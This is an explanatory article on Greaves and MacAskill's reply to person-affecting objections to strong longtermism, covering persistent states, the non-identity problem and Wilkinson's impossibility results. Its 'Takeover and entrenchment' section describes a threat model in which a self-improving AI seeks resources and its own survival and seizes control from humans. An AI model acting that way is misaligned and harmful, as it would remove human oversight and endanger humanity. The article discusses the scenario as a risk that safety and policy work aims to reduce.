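# Greaves and MacAskill's reply to person-affecting objections to strong longtermism

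## Strong longtermism and the person-affecting objection

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that we should take particular care that the far future goes well. Strong longtermism is the bolder thesis that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. Its best-known defenders are the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they stated the thesis precisely and argued for it. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

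The usual argument for strong longtermism starts from human extinction. If humanity dies out soon, an enormous number of people who could have had good lives will never exist, so even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to be worth more than anything we could do for people today. Many philosophers object that if these people never exist, it is hard to see who has lost anything. This worry underlies person-affecting views, on which, roughly, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill reply that strong longtermism does not need the extinction argument, because we can also improve the lives of future people who will exist in any case.

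### The thesis

Axiology is the theory of which outcomes or prospects are better than others. It leaves open what anyone ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill defend an axiological thesis and a matching deontic one, about what one ought to choose, and the axiological thesis comes first. It concerns "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it has two clauses:

- (i) Any option that comes near-best overall is also "near-best for the far future".
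- (ii) Any option that comes near-best overall also does far more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, and they suggest 100 years from the decision. They measure benefits as gains over a status quo, which in their examples is wasting the money. An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest benefit available. They don't specify a proportion, but if it were nine-tenths and the best option did 1,000 units of good, every option that did at least 900 would be near-best.

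All of this concerns *ex ante* value, the value an option has given the information available at the time of the decision. The usual measure is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A project with one chance in a thousand of saving 5,000 lives saves five lives in expectation, though it will almost certainly save none.

Greaves and MacAskill's thesis concerns how a society or an individual spends money with no restriction on the cause, and how a person chooses a career. It can be true even if the same claim about every other decision is false. The September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* referred instead to "a wide class of decision situations". Near-future benefits can be large under the thesis, as long as the available far-future benefits are many times larger.

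Both clauses follow if we can do much more good for the far future than for the near future. Suppose the most good we can do for the far future, without net harm in the near future, is 100 units, and the most we can do for the near future is 10. The best option overall must do at least 100 units of good, since an option that does that much is available. At most 10 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 90 come from the far future. That is at least nine-tenths of the far-future maximum, as clause (i) requires, and at least nine times the near-future benefit, as clause (ii) requires. It remains to be shown that the real numbers differ this much.

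### The extinction argument

Greaves and MacAskill use the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions as their near-future benchmark. Based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they estimate that saving a life this way costs around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. A more speculative project might do better, but they think their argument would largely hold even if the benchmark were considerably higher.

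The far-future side starts with an estimate of the number of future lives. If humanity lasts a million years (10⁴ centuries), a plausible span for a mammal species, and there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate because it gives no weight to space settlement or conscious digital minds. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, based on a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System with 10²⁷ biological lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they believe any reasonable figure is at least that high.

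The estimates rise so steeply because they are expected numbers of people, and scenarios with very many people can dominate an average even when they are unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. But if an estimate assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, giving a 1% chance to a trillion lives a century for 100 million years instead raises the total about a hundredfold.

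Extinction matters to the argument because it is a persistent state, meaning one that we should expect to last extremely long once the world enters it. Humans will not evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, though less so, which means that an action that makes survival more likely than extinction has effects that do not fade. On the lowest of the three estimates, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, so lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a million lives in expectation.

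Whether reducing extinction risk is a better use of money than bednets depends on what the reduction costs. Greaves and MacAskill consider two cases. One is a search for the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across, costing up to $1.2 billion. The other is spending $250 billion on healthcare systems, which they assume would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction by pandemic over the next century by 1%.

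| Expected future lives | Value of a 10⁻⁸ fall in extinction risk | Extra lives per $100, asteroid search | Extra lives per $100, pandemic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 1 million lives | 0.00003 | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 10 billion lives | 0.3 | 200 |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 10 quadrillion lives | 300,000 | 200 million |

Both projects exceed the benchmark of 0.025 on the low and main estimates but fall below it on the restricted one, though the pandemic spending does so only slightly. The extinction argument therefore depends on some chance of a very large future, even before any ethical questions arise.

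To calculate the value of these extra lives, Greaves and MacAskill assume the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. *Population axiology*, Greaves's 2017 survey of the field, gives this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Ten people at welfare 50 make 500, and an eleventh at 50 makes 550. If the eleventh person never exists, the outcome is 50 units worse than it could have been. The extinction argument counts a loss of this kind for each of 10¹⁴ or more future lives, on the further assumption that those lives will on average be clearly good.

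Stating the result in "lives saved" makes it easy to miss that the million lives in the table would otherwise never begin. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the risk of losing all of them saves 80 of them in expectation.

### The objection

Greaves and MacAskill state the objection themselves. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. If humanity goes extinct early, no future person is worse off as a result, because the people who would have lived never exist.
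2. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
3. So the absence of future people does not make extinction worse.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who holds the total view has to reject premise 2. The conclusion concerns only the absence of future people. If an engineered virus kills eight billion people, that is worse for each of them, and a person-affecting view can count every death. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, notes wide agreement that the interests of people now alive give us some reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

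That reason does little for strong longtermism, however. The deaths of people now alive fall almost entirely on the near side of the 100-year line, so preventing them is a near-future benefit. They are also too few to carry the calculation. Take the pandemic spending again and count only the eight billion people alive today: by averting extinction, $100 saves about 0.0000015 of a life, thousands of times less than bednets do. (It would also avert smaller pandemics, which this figure leaves out.)

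Premise 2 is appealing. Derek Parfit described the thought behind it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no one exists to complain. Thornley compares the decision to a victimless crime, which may on reflection not be a crime at all. The total view, by contrast, seems to imply that the couple had some moral reason to have the child, simply because the child would have enjoyed life. Greaves points out that this reason may be weak and easily overridden, but many people deny that the couple had any such reason.

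Others come to person-affecting views because of what the total view implies about very large populations. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people at welfare 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view the second outcome is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Premise 2 offers a way to resist it, at least when the two trillion include the original ten billion. Each of the original people would lose 99 units of welfare, and under this premise the existence of the additional people would not make up for that loss. Some philosophers answer that the conclusion is less repugnant than it looks, or that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it.

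### Neutrality and the procreation asymmetry

Most person-affecting views include some version of neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose Ann exists at welfare 50, and we could add Ben at 80 without affecting her. On the total view, adding Ben makes the outcome better because total welfare rises from 50 to 130. Neutrality implies that the outcome is neither better nor worse with Ben in it.

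"Neither better nor worse" cannot simply mean "equally good", for a reason Greaves takes from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose we could add the same person at welfare 5 or at welfare 100. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, but the one with welfare 100 is clearly better. A defender of neutrality therefore has to make a stranger claim, for instance that worlds with and without the extra person are not comparable in value.

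The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones. If a couple know that their child would be miserable, with a welfare level of −20, they ought not to have it. If the child's welfare level would be 80, they may have it or not. Most people find both halves obvious, but the combination is puzzling on the total view, which gives equal weight to a unit of welfare above zero and a unit below zero.

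Applied to the whole human future, the asymmetry can imply that an empty world is better than one in which most lives are good. Suppose a future contains ten people, nine at welfare 50 and one at −10, for a total of 440. If the nine good lives count for nothing and the bad one counts against, the future is worth −10, which is worse than an empty world at zero. This result depends on how one builds the asymmetry into an axiology. On some versions, good lives can offset bad ones but add nothing beyond that.

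### The non-identity problem, and narrow and wide views

The most famous difficulty for person-affecting views arises because who is born depends on the exact timing of conception. As M. A. Roberts explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a particular person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and a split-second delay would very probably have meant a different sperm. Any large policy changes when people have children and with whom, so it eventually changes the identity of practically everyone. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

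His Depletion case turns this into a problem. A community can conserve certain natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people over the next two centuries will be slightly better off, but after that the quality of life will be much lower. Suppose the later people have a quality of life of 40 under depletion, while a different set of people would have had 90 under conservation. The people at 40 have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so depletion is not worse for any of them. By premise 2, their lower quality of life therefore does not make depletion the worse choice, which seems plainly wrong.

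This is the non-identity problem. Acts that change future living conditions also change who comes into existence, so a worse future may be worse for nobody. It is the main difficulty with taking premise 2 at face value, and person-affecting theorists divide over how to respond. Replacing worse-off future people with different, better-off ones is an improvement on wide views but not on narrow ones. In Thornley's minimal example, we must choose between one pair of gametes that will produce a person with welfare 1 and another pair that will produce a different person with welfare 100. Neither outcome is better on a narrow view, whereas on a wide view the outcome with welfare 100 is better, although nobody gains from it. Wide views can still respect neutrality, since they need not favour creating the person with welfare 100 over creating nobody.

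Greaves argues against narrow views with a starker case, a choice between a future population in bliss and an equally large but entirely different population in hell. If outcomes are incomparable whenever different people exist in them, bliss is not better than hell. A narrow theorist who accepts the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion, because hellish lives are bad for the people who live them. But the problem returns if the lives in hell are replaced with lives at welfare 1. Some philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, still accept what narrow views imply in cases like Depletion.

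Greaves and MacAskill have always accepted that the extinction argument is vulnerable to person-affecting objections. They are sympathetic to the total view, but in a 2019 draft they described person-affecting views, on anecdotal evidence, as the most popular family of alternatives to it. They also conceded that such views may rate premature extinction as modestly bad, as neutral or, if they include the asymmetry, even as good. The ratings vary because the deaths of existing people count against extinction, the absence of good future lives counts for nothing, and the absence of bad ones may count in its favour. It is hard to be more exact because the usual formulations of person-affecting views do not cover risk, and so do not cover small reductions in the probability of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill concluded that a case for strong longtermism should also include ways of improving the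 far future on the assumption that humanity survives.

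## The reply: improving future lives instead of adding them

Suppose we know that 100 trillion people will live after us whatever we do, and the only open question is how well their lives will go. We could then care about the far future without seeing any value in the creation of people. Greaves and MacAskill rest their reply to the person-affecting objection on choices of roughly this kind. The reply has five steps:

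1. There are persistent states other than extinction that the world may soon enter, and they differ greatly in value.
2. We can shift the odds towards the better ones.
3. Whichever of them the world enters, a very large population will exist.
4. Any plausible axiology counts it as better if a large population of roughly fixed size has higher welfare.
5. The expected gain is many times the best near-future benefit we could provide.

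If step 5 is true, strong longtermism follows just as it did from the extinction argument. Step 4 is much easier to accept than the total view, but the reply depends on more factual claims. Everyone agrees that extinction is permanent, whereas it is much less obvious that a government or a set of values could last for a million years.

### Persistent states

The usual doubt about attempts to improve the far future is that their effects will fade. A later government can repeal a reform, and after a thousand years it may make no difference that it ever passed. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for many decisions. In the 2019 paper, they regarded it as the most serious objection to their axiological thesis.

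Their answer again relies on persistent states, which they define more exactly using a space of every condition the world could be in at a single moment, down to the finest physical detail. History is a path through this space. A persistent state is a region of the space such that, once the path enters it, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The world can still change while the path is inside the region. For example, if the region contains every condition in which one dynasty rules the Earth, cities can rise and fall without the path leaving it.

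Expected time is an average, so a state can be persistent even if it probably won't last. A regime with a 1% chance of surviving for a million centuries has an expected duration of at least 10,000 centuries, even if it will most likely collapse within a decade. Under the looser 2019 definition, an "attractor state" was one in which the world "tends to remain" for an extremely long time.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021), a short essay for a general audience, compares the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. We can make a lasting difference if one hole is much better than another, the ball may soon fall into either, and we have some way of nudging it.

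Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live in the far future whichever of two world orders prevails, with an average welfare of 60 under one and 20 under the other. If we raise the probability of the better order by one in 100,000, the expected gain is 10¹⁴ × 40 × 10⁻⁵, or 40 billion units of welfare. That equals the total welfare of about 670 million lives at welfare 60, and none of it comes from adding people.

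Some longtermists doubt that such choices exist, because they think extinction is the only exception to washing out. If they are right, the reply fails at its first two steps. MacAskill answers them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. His Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several mechanisms that could make present choices last, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but writes that he is not very confident that such events will occur.

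### Takeover and entrenchment

Greaves and MacAskill's main example in their 2021 paper is artificial superintelligence, meaning artificial systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They describe two ways its development could go permanently wrong.

In the takeover scenario, which Greaves and MacAskill draw from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI itself seizes control. A human-level AI could design a better version of itself, which could do the same, and so on until the result was superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it could pursue them more effectively if it had more resources and no one could threaten its survival. It would therefore have an incentive to take over the world and eliminate or permanently suppress humans. Given the difference in ability, it would probably succeed.

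In the entrenchment scenario, a human ruler seizes control first. An authoritarian country develops superintelligence far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. The leader suppresses competing ideologies, an AI police force prevents rebellions, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. The remaining threat is the leader's death, which the leader could get around by handing power to an AI successor with the same goals, either programmed in directly or learned from the leader's speech and behaviour. Greaves and MacAskill also consider "mind uploading", in which a computer emulates a scan of the leader's brain.

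Both scenarios end with an AI in charge, and it would avoid the usual causes of a regime's fall. It would not age, it could copy itself as easily as we copy software, and it could monitor every part of society. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that its power could last as long as civilisation does. The value of the resulting world would depend considerably on the AI's goals, so futures controlled by AIs with different goals are persistent states of different value.

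Greaves and MacAskill expect the number of future beings in both scenarios to be very large. A ruler that wants to build the grandest possible temples, do research or, in Bostrom's toy example, make as many paperclips as possible would find a large workforce useful. It would also find more resources useful, which is a reason to settle other star systems. An authoritarian might want a great many human followers as well.

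The workforce might consist almost entirely of AIs. Greaves and MacAskill count them among future people if they are conscious and have a moral status at least comparable to ours, and they note that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness. The takeover scenario depends heavily on AIs counting as people. If an AI kills every human and its machines feel nothing, no one with any welfare is left, and the person-affecting objection applies as it does to any other extinction. Entrenched rule over human subjects does not depend on AI consciousness in this way.

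Greaves and MacAskill point to two kinds of work for shifting the odds. Technical safety research aims to ensure that AI systems do what we intend, and policy work aims at cooperation between countries and companies. Technical success alone would not prevent entrenchment, since the ruler's plan depends on an AI that does what its owner intends.

### Why most axiologies agree

Greaves and MacAskill say that the value of improving lives in a large, roughly fixed-size population is "robust to plausible variations in population-ethical assumptions". This is partly because, when the number of people is held constant, total welfare goes up exactly when average welfare does. Views that rank outcomes by average welfare, or that subtract a fixed amount from total welfare for each person who exists, therefore agree with the total view about which outcome is better. Southan (2022), summarizing a paper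 by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes the reply as an appeal to the average well-being of future people. The theories can rank outcomes differently when the number of people changes, which is why they disagree so sharply about extinction.

Person-affecting views do not rank outcomes by totals or averages, so they need separate treatment. Greaves and MacAskill rely on wide views, which typically pair each member of the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare welfare pair by pair. For example, if one outcome has 1,000 people at welfare 20 and another has a different 1,000 people at 60, the second is better because welfare is 40 higher in every pair. Greaves and MacAskill expect wide views to tend to agree with total utilitarianism about the AI catastrophes. Narrow views do not agree with it, but Greaves and MacAskill dismiss narrow views as implausible.

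Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* provides some independent support for step 4. He proves a series of impossibility results to show that anyone who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways of benefiting vast numbers of future people must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He suspects that these are worse than accepting longtermism, and thinks critics would do better to dispute longtermism's factual claims.

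People can agree that a change is an improvement but disagree about how large it is. The size matters in step 5, which compares the far-future gain with the lives that bednets save now. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that the precise numbers depend on the axiology and declined to work them out for any axiology except total utilitarianism. The 2021 calculations also assume total utilitarianism. Step 5 therefore still needs an argument for a person-affecting reader.

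### How the reply changed

Besides superintelligence, the 2019 paper gives two examples of persistent states other than extinction. One is climate change, which could slow growth indefinitely, reduce the population that the planet can support, or destroy species and coral reefs for good. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether it qualifies, because a warmer climate might be permanently worse to live in, or it might mainly force people through a difficult period of adaptation that eventually ends. It is also an awkward example for this reply, because it could change the size of the future population as well as its welfare.

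The remaining 2019 example is a world government. It might grow out of the United Nations, follow a third world war, or result from one country's global dominance. Governments have often changed through competition with other states, but a strong world government would have no rivals. AI-controlled police and armies could protect it from revolts and coups. If a few powerful nations wrote its constitution around their own interests, everyone else might live with the consequences for as long as it lasted. Greaves and MacAskill suggested that a philanthropist could fund research on better political decision-making, or set money aside to influence the founding of such a government.

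By 2021, Greaves and MacAskill use only superintelligence as their example, saying that they do so for concreteness. A footnote mentions totalitarian world government and the values on which the world converges as other possible areas. In an essay from the same year, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley still use climate change alongside AI. They also state the reply more broadly, as a reason for people with "person-affecting, asymmetric, and pessimistic views" to be strong longtermists.

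In a smaller change, Greaves and MacAskill cite the philosopher Ralf Bader differently. In 2019 they listed him among the wide theorists, whose views support the reply. In 2021 they cite him for the opposite kind of theory, on which any two populations of different sizes are incomparable, and reject it as implausible. They have to reject it because the reply assumes only a "roughly" fixed population size, and the theory can compare populations only if they are exactly the same size. It implies, for example, that a hundred trillion people in bliss are not better off as a population than a hundred trillion and one people in misery.

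The current version of the paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves and colleagues edited for Oxford University Press in 2025. Its central thesis has stayed stable. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, another chapter in the book, Greaves and Tarsney quote a 2023 version of the paper whose one-line statement of strong longtermism matches the 2021 wording exactly.

### The world-government calculation

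In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill illustrated step 5 with a philanthropist called Shivani, who has $10,000 to spend. Suppose she accepts the following:

- There is a 1% chance of a transition to a world government in the next century.
- Well-targeted grants of $1 billion would raise the well-being in an average future life under that government by 0.1%.
- There is a 0.1% chance that this effect lasts until the end of civilisation.
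- There are 10¹⁵ lives to come.

The $1 billion then does as much good as saving 10 million lives (10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001). If the benefits are proportional to the spending, Shivani's $10,000 does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about three lives, at the 2019 estimate of $3,500 per life.

This calculation suits the reply well because all 100 lives' worth of good comes from making lives better, and none from preventing extinction. But the margin is fairly thin with the 2021 paper's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which lowers the figure to 10 lives, against 2.5 saved by bednets at $4,000 per life. The gain per person is also tiny, since a life at welfare 50 would rise to 50.05. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of tiny benefits can outweigh a few saved lives will therefore resist the result, whatever they think about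 creating people.

### The superintelligence calculation

The 2021 figures for AI are much larger. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence between 1% and 10%. They use 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where one would otherwise happen. That lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the $1 billion is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives per $100.

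However, part of this figure comes from extinction. Greaves and MacAskill define the catastrophe as one "as bad as or worse than human extinction", which covers both an empty world and a populated world that is no better than an empty one. The distinction doesn't matter on the total view, but it does on a person-affecting view, where the absence of future people in the empty world has no moral weight.

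A future can have zero value because nobody exists in it, or because a vast population has lives whose total value is zero. Only the second kind helps the reply, and the later writings do not separate the two either. In the essay with Thornley, the AI catastrophe leaves humanity's future "near-worthless". MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value" futures, and treats improving the futures in which we survive as a different project.

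Still, the second kind only needs to be a very small part of the total for AI spending to match bednets. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, which is 0.025% of the 100 lives per $100 estimated for AI spending.

| Expected future lives | Lives per $100, all AI catastrophes | Share needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 1 in 40 million |
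| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion |

If 1% of the benefit on the restricted estimate came from preventing bad survival, spending $100 would do as much good as saving one life, forty times what it achieves through bednets. Strong longtermism requires the far-future benefit to be "much larger", so merely matching bednets would not be enough. If "much larger" means ten times, the required share rises from 0.025%, where the two are equal, to 0.25%.

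The break-even share assumes that the reader values improving future lives as highly as the total view does, and that about as many people exist in the bad future as in the good one. It needs no further assumption about how bad the bad future is. On the total view, a populated future can be as bad as extinction only if its total welfare is zero or less, so replacing it with a good future must be worth at least one good life per person. The calculation leaves out milder cases, in which most people have lives worth living under a mediocre regime. Including them would increase the benefit.

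The restricted estimate leaves out digital minds, so the share in that row of the table must come from futures in which human beings live on under an AI or a dictator. The scenario with a vast workforce of conscious machines belongs with the larger estimates.

The argument depends on the share of the benefit, which may differ from the share of the risk. If a tenth of the probability of catastrophe is the probability of permanent dictatorship, but the whole $1 billion is spent on technical research that prevents only extinction, then none of the benefit counts.

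Less favourable inputs can also eliminate the advantage over bednets. Greaves and MacAskill give an example with 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and a 0.001% proportional reduction in that risk for $1 billion. On these figures, $100 is worth only 0.001 lives, well below bednets even before a person-affecting reader removes anything from the estimate. They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious.

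### If the future is bad on balance

The reply also applies if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation, as some people think, because future lives will contain more suffering than happiness. On that view, preventing extinction does harm. But suppose 10¹⁴ people will exist in any case, with an average welfare of −30 under one regime and −10 under another. The second is better by 20 units per person, although an empty world would be better than either. Greaves and MacAskill say work on AI safety and policy aims to improve the trajectory of civilisation whether or not that trajectory starts out "better than nothing". On asymmetric views, which give suffering extra weight, the gain of 20 units counts for even more.

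A person-affecting reader can set the extinction part of the AI calculation at zero, but a pessimist, who thinks the future is bad in expectation, has to subtract it from the benefit of preventing the worst regimes, because on that view preventing extinction makes things worse.

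## Different people: the non-identity problem

Step 4 of the reply is the claim that the future is better if a large population of roughly fixed size has higher welfare. But keeping a dictator from power, like any large policy, also changes who is born. If 10¹⁴ people live at an average welfare of 60 instead of 20, the people in the higher-welfare future are no better off than they would have been under the dictator, because they would not have existed.

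### Better for nobody

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, uses this fact against longtermism. The book under review argues from three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant thinks the last premise is false. Suppose a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. It is not better for Angela never to exist, and it is not good for Bob to exist, since intuitively existence is never better for a person than non-existence. Plant concludes that all we can do for the far future is "cause someone not to exist and someone else to exist instead".

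Even if we cannot benefit Bob by creating him, the reply depends only on the claim that a future with Bob at 60 is better than one with Angela at 20. Plant acknowledges that the total view supports this claim, and complains that MacAskill presents a disputed theory as uncontroversial. But average views and wide person-affecting views also support the claim. Plant's inference from "better for nobody" to "not better" requires a narrow person-affecting view.

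The philosopher David Heyd defends a view on which, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, two outcomes are incomparable whenever their populations are not identical. They answer in a footnote that such views are implausible "for precisely this reason". By itself, this only reports an intuition. Heyd already accepts the incomparability, so pointing it out gives him no new reason to change his mind.

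A stronger argument is that bednets also change who is born. A child who survives malaria may have children, and the people she meets will have theirs at slightly different times. The worlds with and without the bednets soon contain different people, so on Heyd's view neither is better. Critics of longtermism usually want us to help people who are alive now, so they can hardly use a theory on which saving a child's life does not make the world better.

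The natural repair is to compare two outcomes only by how well they go for the people who exist in both. Bednets then make the world better because they benefit people who are already alive, regardless of who is born later. The far future doesn't affect the comparison, since nobody living then exists in both outcomes. This version is a serious rival to longtermism, and Greaves and MacAskill do not answer it in the footnote.

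### Matching people across outcomes

Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a wide view, on which different people can stand in for each other. A person's peak is the highest welfare they have in any of the available outcomes, with non-existence counting as zero. An option's harm is the total amount by which the people who exist if it is chosen fall short of their peaks, and an option is permissible only if no other option does less harm.

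Meacham applies this to Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who wants a child. If she has one now, it will have a welfare of 5. If she waits until she is 21, she will have a different child, with a welfare of 10. Her own welfare is 10 either way. If we treat the children as two separate people, each is at its peak, so neither option does harm and she may choose either. If we treat them as one person for the comparison, the earlier child falls 5 units short of its peak, so she ought to wait.

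The result therefore depends on how we match people. Meacham takes the idea of matching people from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if a counterpart of Bob, someone relevantly similar to him in another possible world, is a plumber. For Lewis, who counts as a counterpart varies with the context of the conversation. Meacham does not want the girl's duty to vary like this, so he proposes a separate way of pairing people for moral judgments. If we pair everyone under the dictator with someone under the better regime, the dictatorship does 40 units of harm per person, or 4 × 10¹⁵ in total.

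A narrow theorist will ask why the pairing should matter. Person-affecting views are attractive because they connect wrongdoing to a victim, and the child with a welfare of 5 cannot complain that someone else would have had 10. The main reason to pair the children is that it gives the verdict most of us want. Meacham's theory shows that a person-affecting theorist can count the better regime as an improvement, but a theorist who doubts that verdict can reject the pairing too.

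### When the replaced lives are bad

Some futures matter on narrow views even without any matching. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) compares two cases in which Adam represents the current generation and Eve, Cain and Abel represent possible future people. In one, Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly good lives, but we could replace them with three different people who would have much better lives by making Adam somewhat worse off. On a narrow view we should not replace them, since Adam would have a complaint if we did and nobody would have a complaint if we didn't.

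Suppose that Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly bad lives. Each would have a complaint about being created, and together these complaints could easily outweigh Adam's. Thomas concludes that a great many views, including narrow ones, support efforts to reduce "the number and severity of bad future lives". Heyd's view is an exception if every change of population makes outcomes incomparable.

This gives many narrow theorists a version of the reply. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would have lives at a welfare level of −50 under a cruel and permanent regime, and that preventing one such life matters as much as saving someone who would go on to have a life at 50. Spending $1 billion on bednets would save 250,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of AI work would have to lower the probability of the cruel regime by one in 400 million, which is 1/4,000 of the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill estimate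 for AI catastrophes of all kinds. A dictatorship whose subjects all have lives barely worth living would add nothing to this calculation, however long it lasted.

### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson directs his results at critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, and he counts Plant among them. They have to deny In-Principle Longtermism, which compares two options. The first certainly makes everyone now alive better off. The second has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of changing the far future, which would then contain entirely different people, and otherwise changes nothing. In-Principle Longtermism is true if the second option is better in at least one possible case.

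Wilkinson starts with two outcomes and no risk. In "Great Present, Okay Future", present people have great lives and a larger number of future people have merely okay ones. In "Okay Present, Great Future", present people have okay lives and a different set of future people have great ones. Here is an example with numbers:

| | Great Present, Okay Future | Okay Present, Great Future |
|---|---|---|
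| Present people | 10 at welfare 10 | the same 10 at welfare 2 |
| Future people | 1,000 at welfare 2 | 1,100 others at welfare 10 |
| Total welfare | 2,100 | 11,020 |
| Average welfare | 2.08 | 9.93 |
| Variance | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The second outcome has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality, measured by variance. A critic who denies that it is better must reject the principle that an outcome with all three advantages is better, which Wilkinson calls Average-Total-Equality Dominance. He does not think this is much of a problem for the critic, because some established theories already violate the principle. The example needs the extra 100 people because, with 1,000 future people in each outcome, the variances would be equal and the principle would not apply.

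His next two results work with equal numbers. They are easiest to follow with three people in each outcome:

| | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Flo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present | 10 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Great Future | 2 | – | – | 10 | 10 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 10 | – | 2 | – | 2 |

Suppose we keep the welfare levels in Great Future but give them to Ada, Ben and Cal, so that Ada and Ben are at 10 and Cal is at 2. By Anonymity, the principle that it does not matter who has which level, this outcome is exactly as good as Great Future. It contains the same people as Great Present, and Ben is better off while nobody is worse off. It is therefore better than Great Present by Same-Person Pareto, which covers only outcomes with the same people in them. If betterness is transitive, Great Future is also better than Great Present. To deny this, the critic has to reject Anonymity,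 Same-Person Pareto or transitivity.

Most critics would reject Anonymity, so Wilkinson replaces it with Same-Number Comparability, which says that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, either one is better or they are equally good. Each pair of outcomes in the table has one person in common, and the critic thinks that better lives for different people never outweigh that person's loss. So Great Future is not better than Great Present (because of Ada's loss), the third outcome is not better than Great Future (because of Dee's), and Great Present is not better than the third outcome (because of Ben's). Ben and Dee live in the future, but this makes no difference, since Same-Person Pareto implies that when people live does not matter in itself.

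If all three outcomes are comparable and betterness is transitive, they must be equally good. Raising Cal from 2 to 10 in Great Present makes that outcome better than before, and so better than the third outcome. But Ben, the only person who exists in both outcomes, is worse off in Great Present, and the only gain is that the other two people are at 10 instead of 2. The critic said that this could never be an improvement. To avoid the contradiction, the critic must give up Same-Number Comparability, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity.

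The other results add risk. A critic might grant that a great future is better when it is certain, but deny that a one-in-1,000 chance of one can be better than a sure benefit to people today. Assuming transitivity, this position also has costs:

- **Timidity.** We can exchange a certain great future for a slightly less likely but vastly better one, and repeat the exchange until the probability is one in 1,000. The critic has to stop somewhere, and say that no gain in welfare, however large, makes up for a further tiny fall in probability.
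- ***Ex ante* Pareto.** Suppose future people can have either a certain welfare of 10 or one chance in 1,000 of 9,000 and otherwise 2. The gamble has an expected welfare of about 11, so by that measure it is better for each of them, and present people are unaffected. The critic must deny that an option is better when it offers some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, or deny that the gamble improves anyone's prospects. Adopting a more cautious measure of prospects does not help, unless it is timid in the way just described.
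- **Separability.** The comparison of two options should not depend on events that neither affects, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson combines this with Anonymity and two weak principles. One is that a world with a single person in it is better if that person is better off. The other, Stochastic Dominance, favours an option that is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Together they entail In-Principle Longtermism, even if we do not assume that a certain great future is better.

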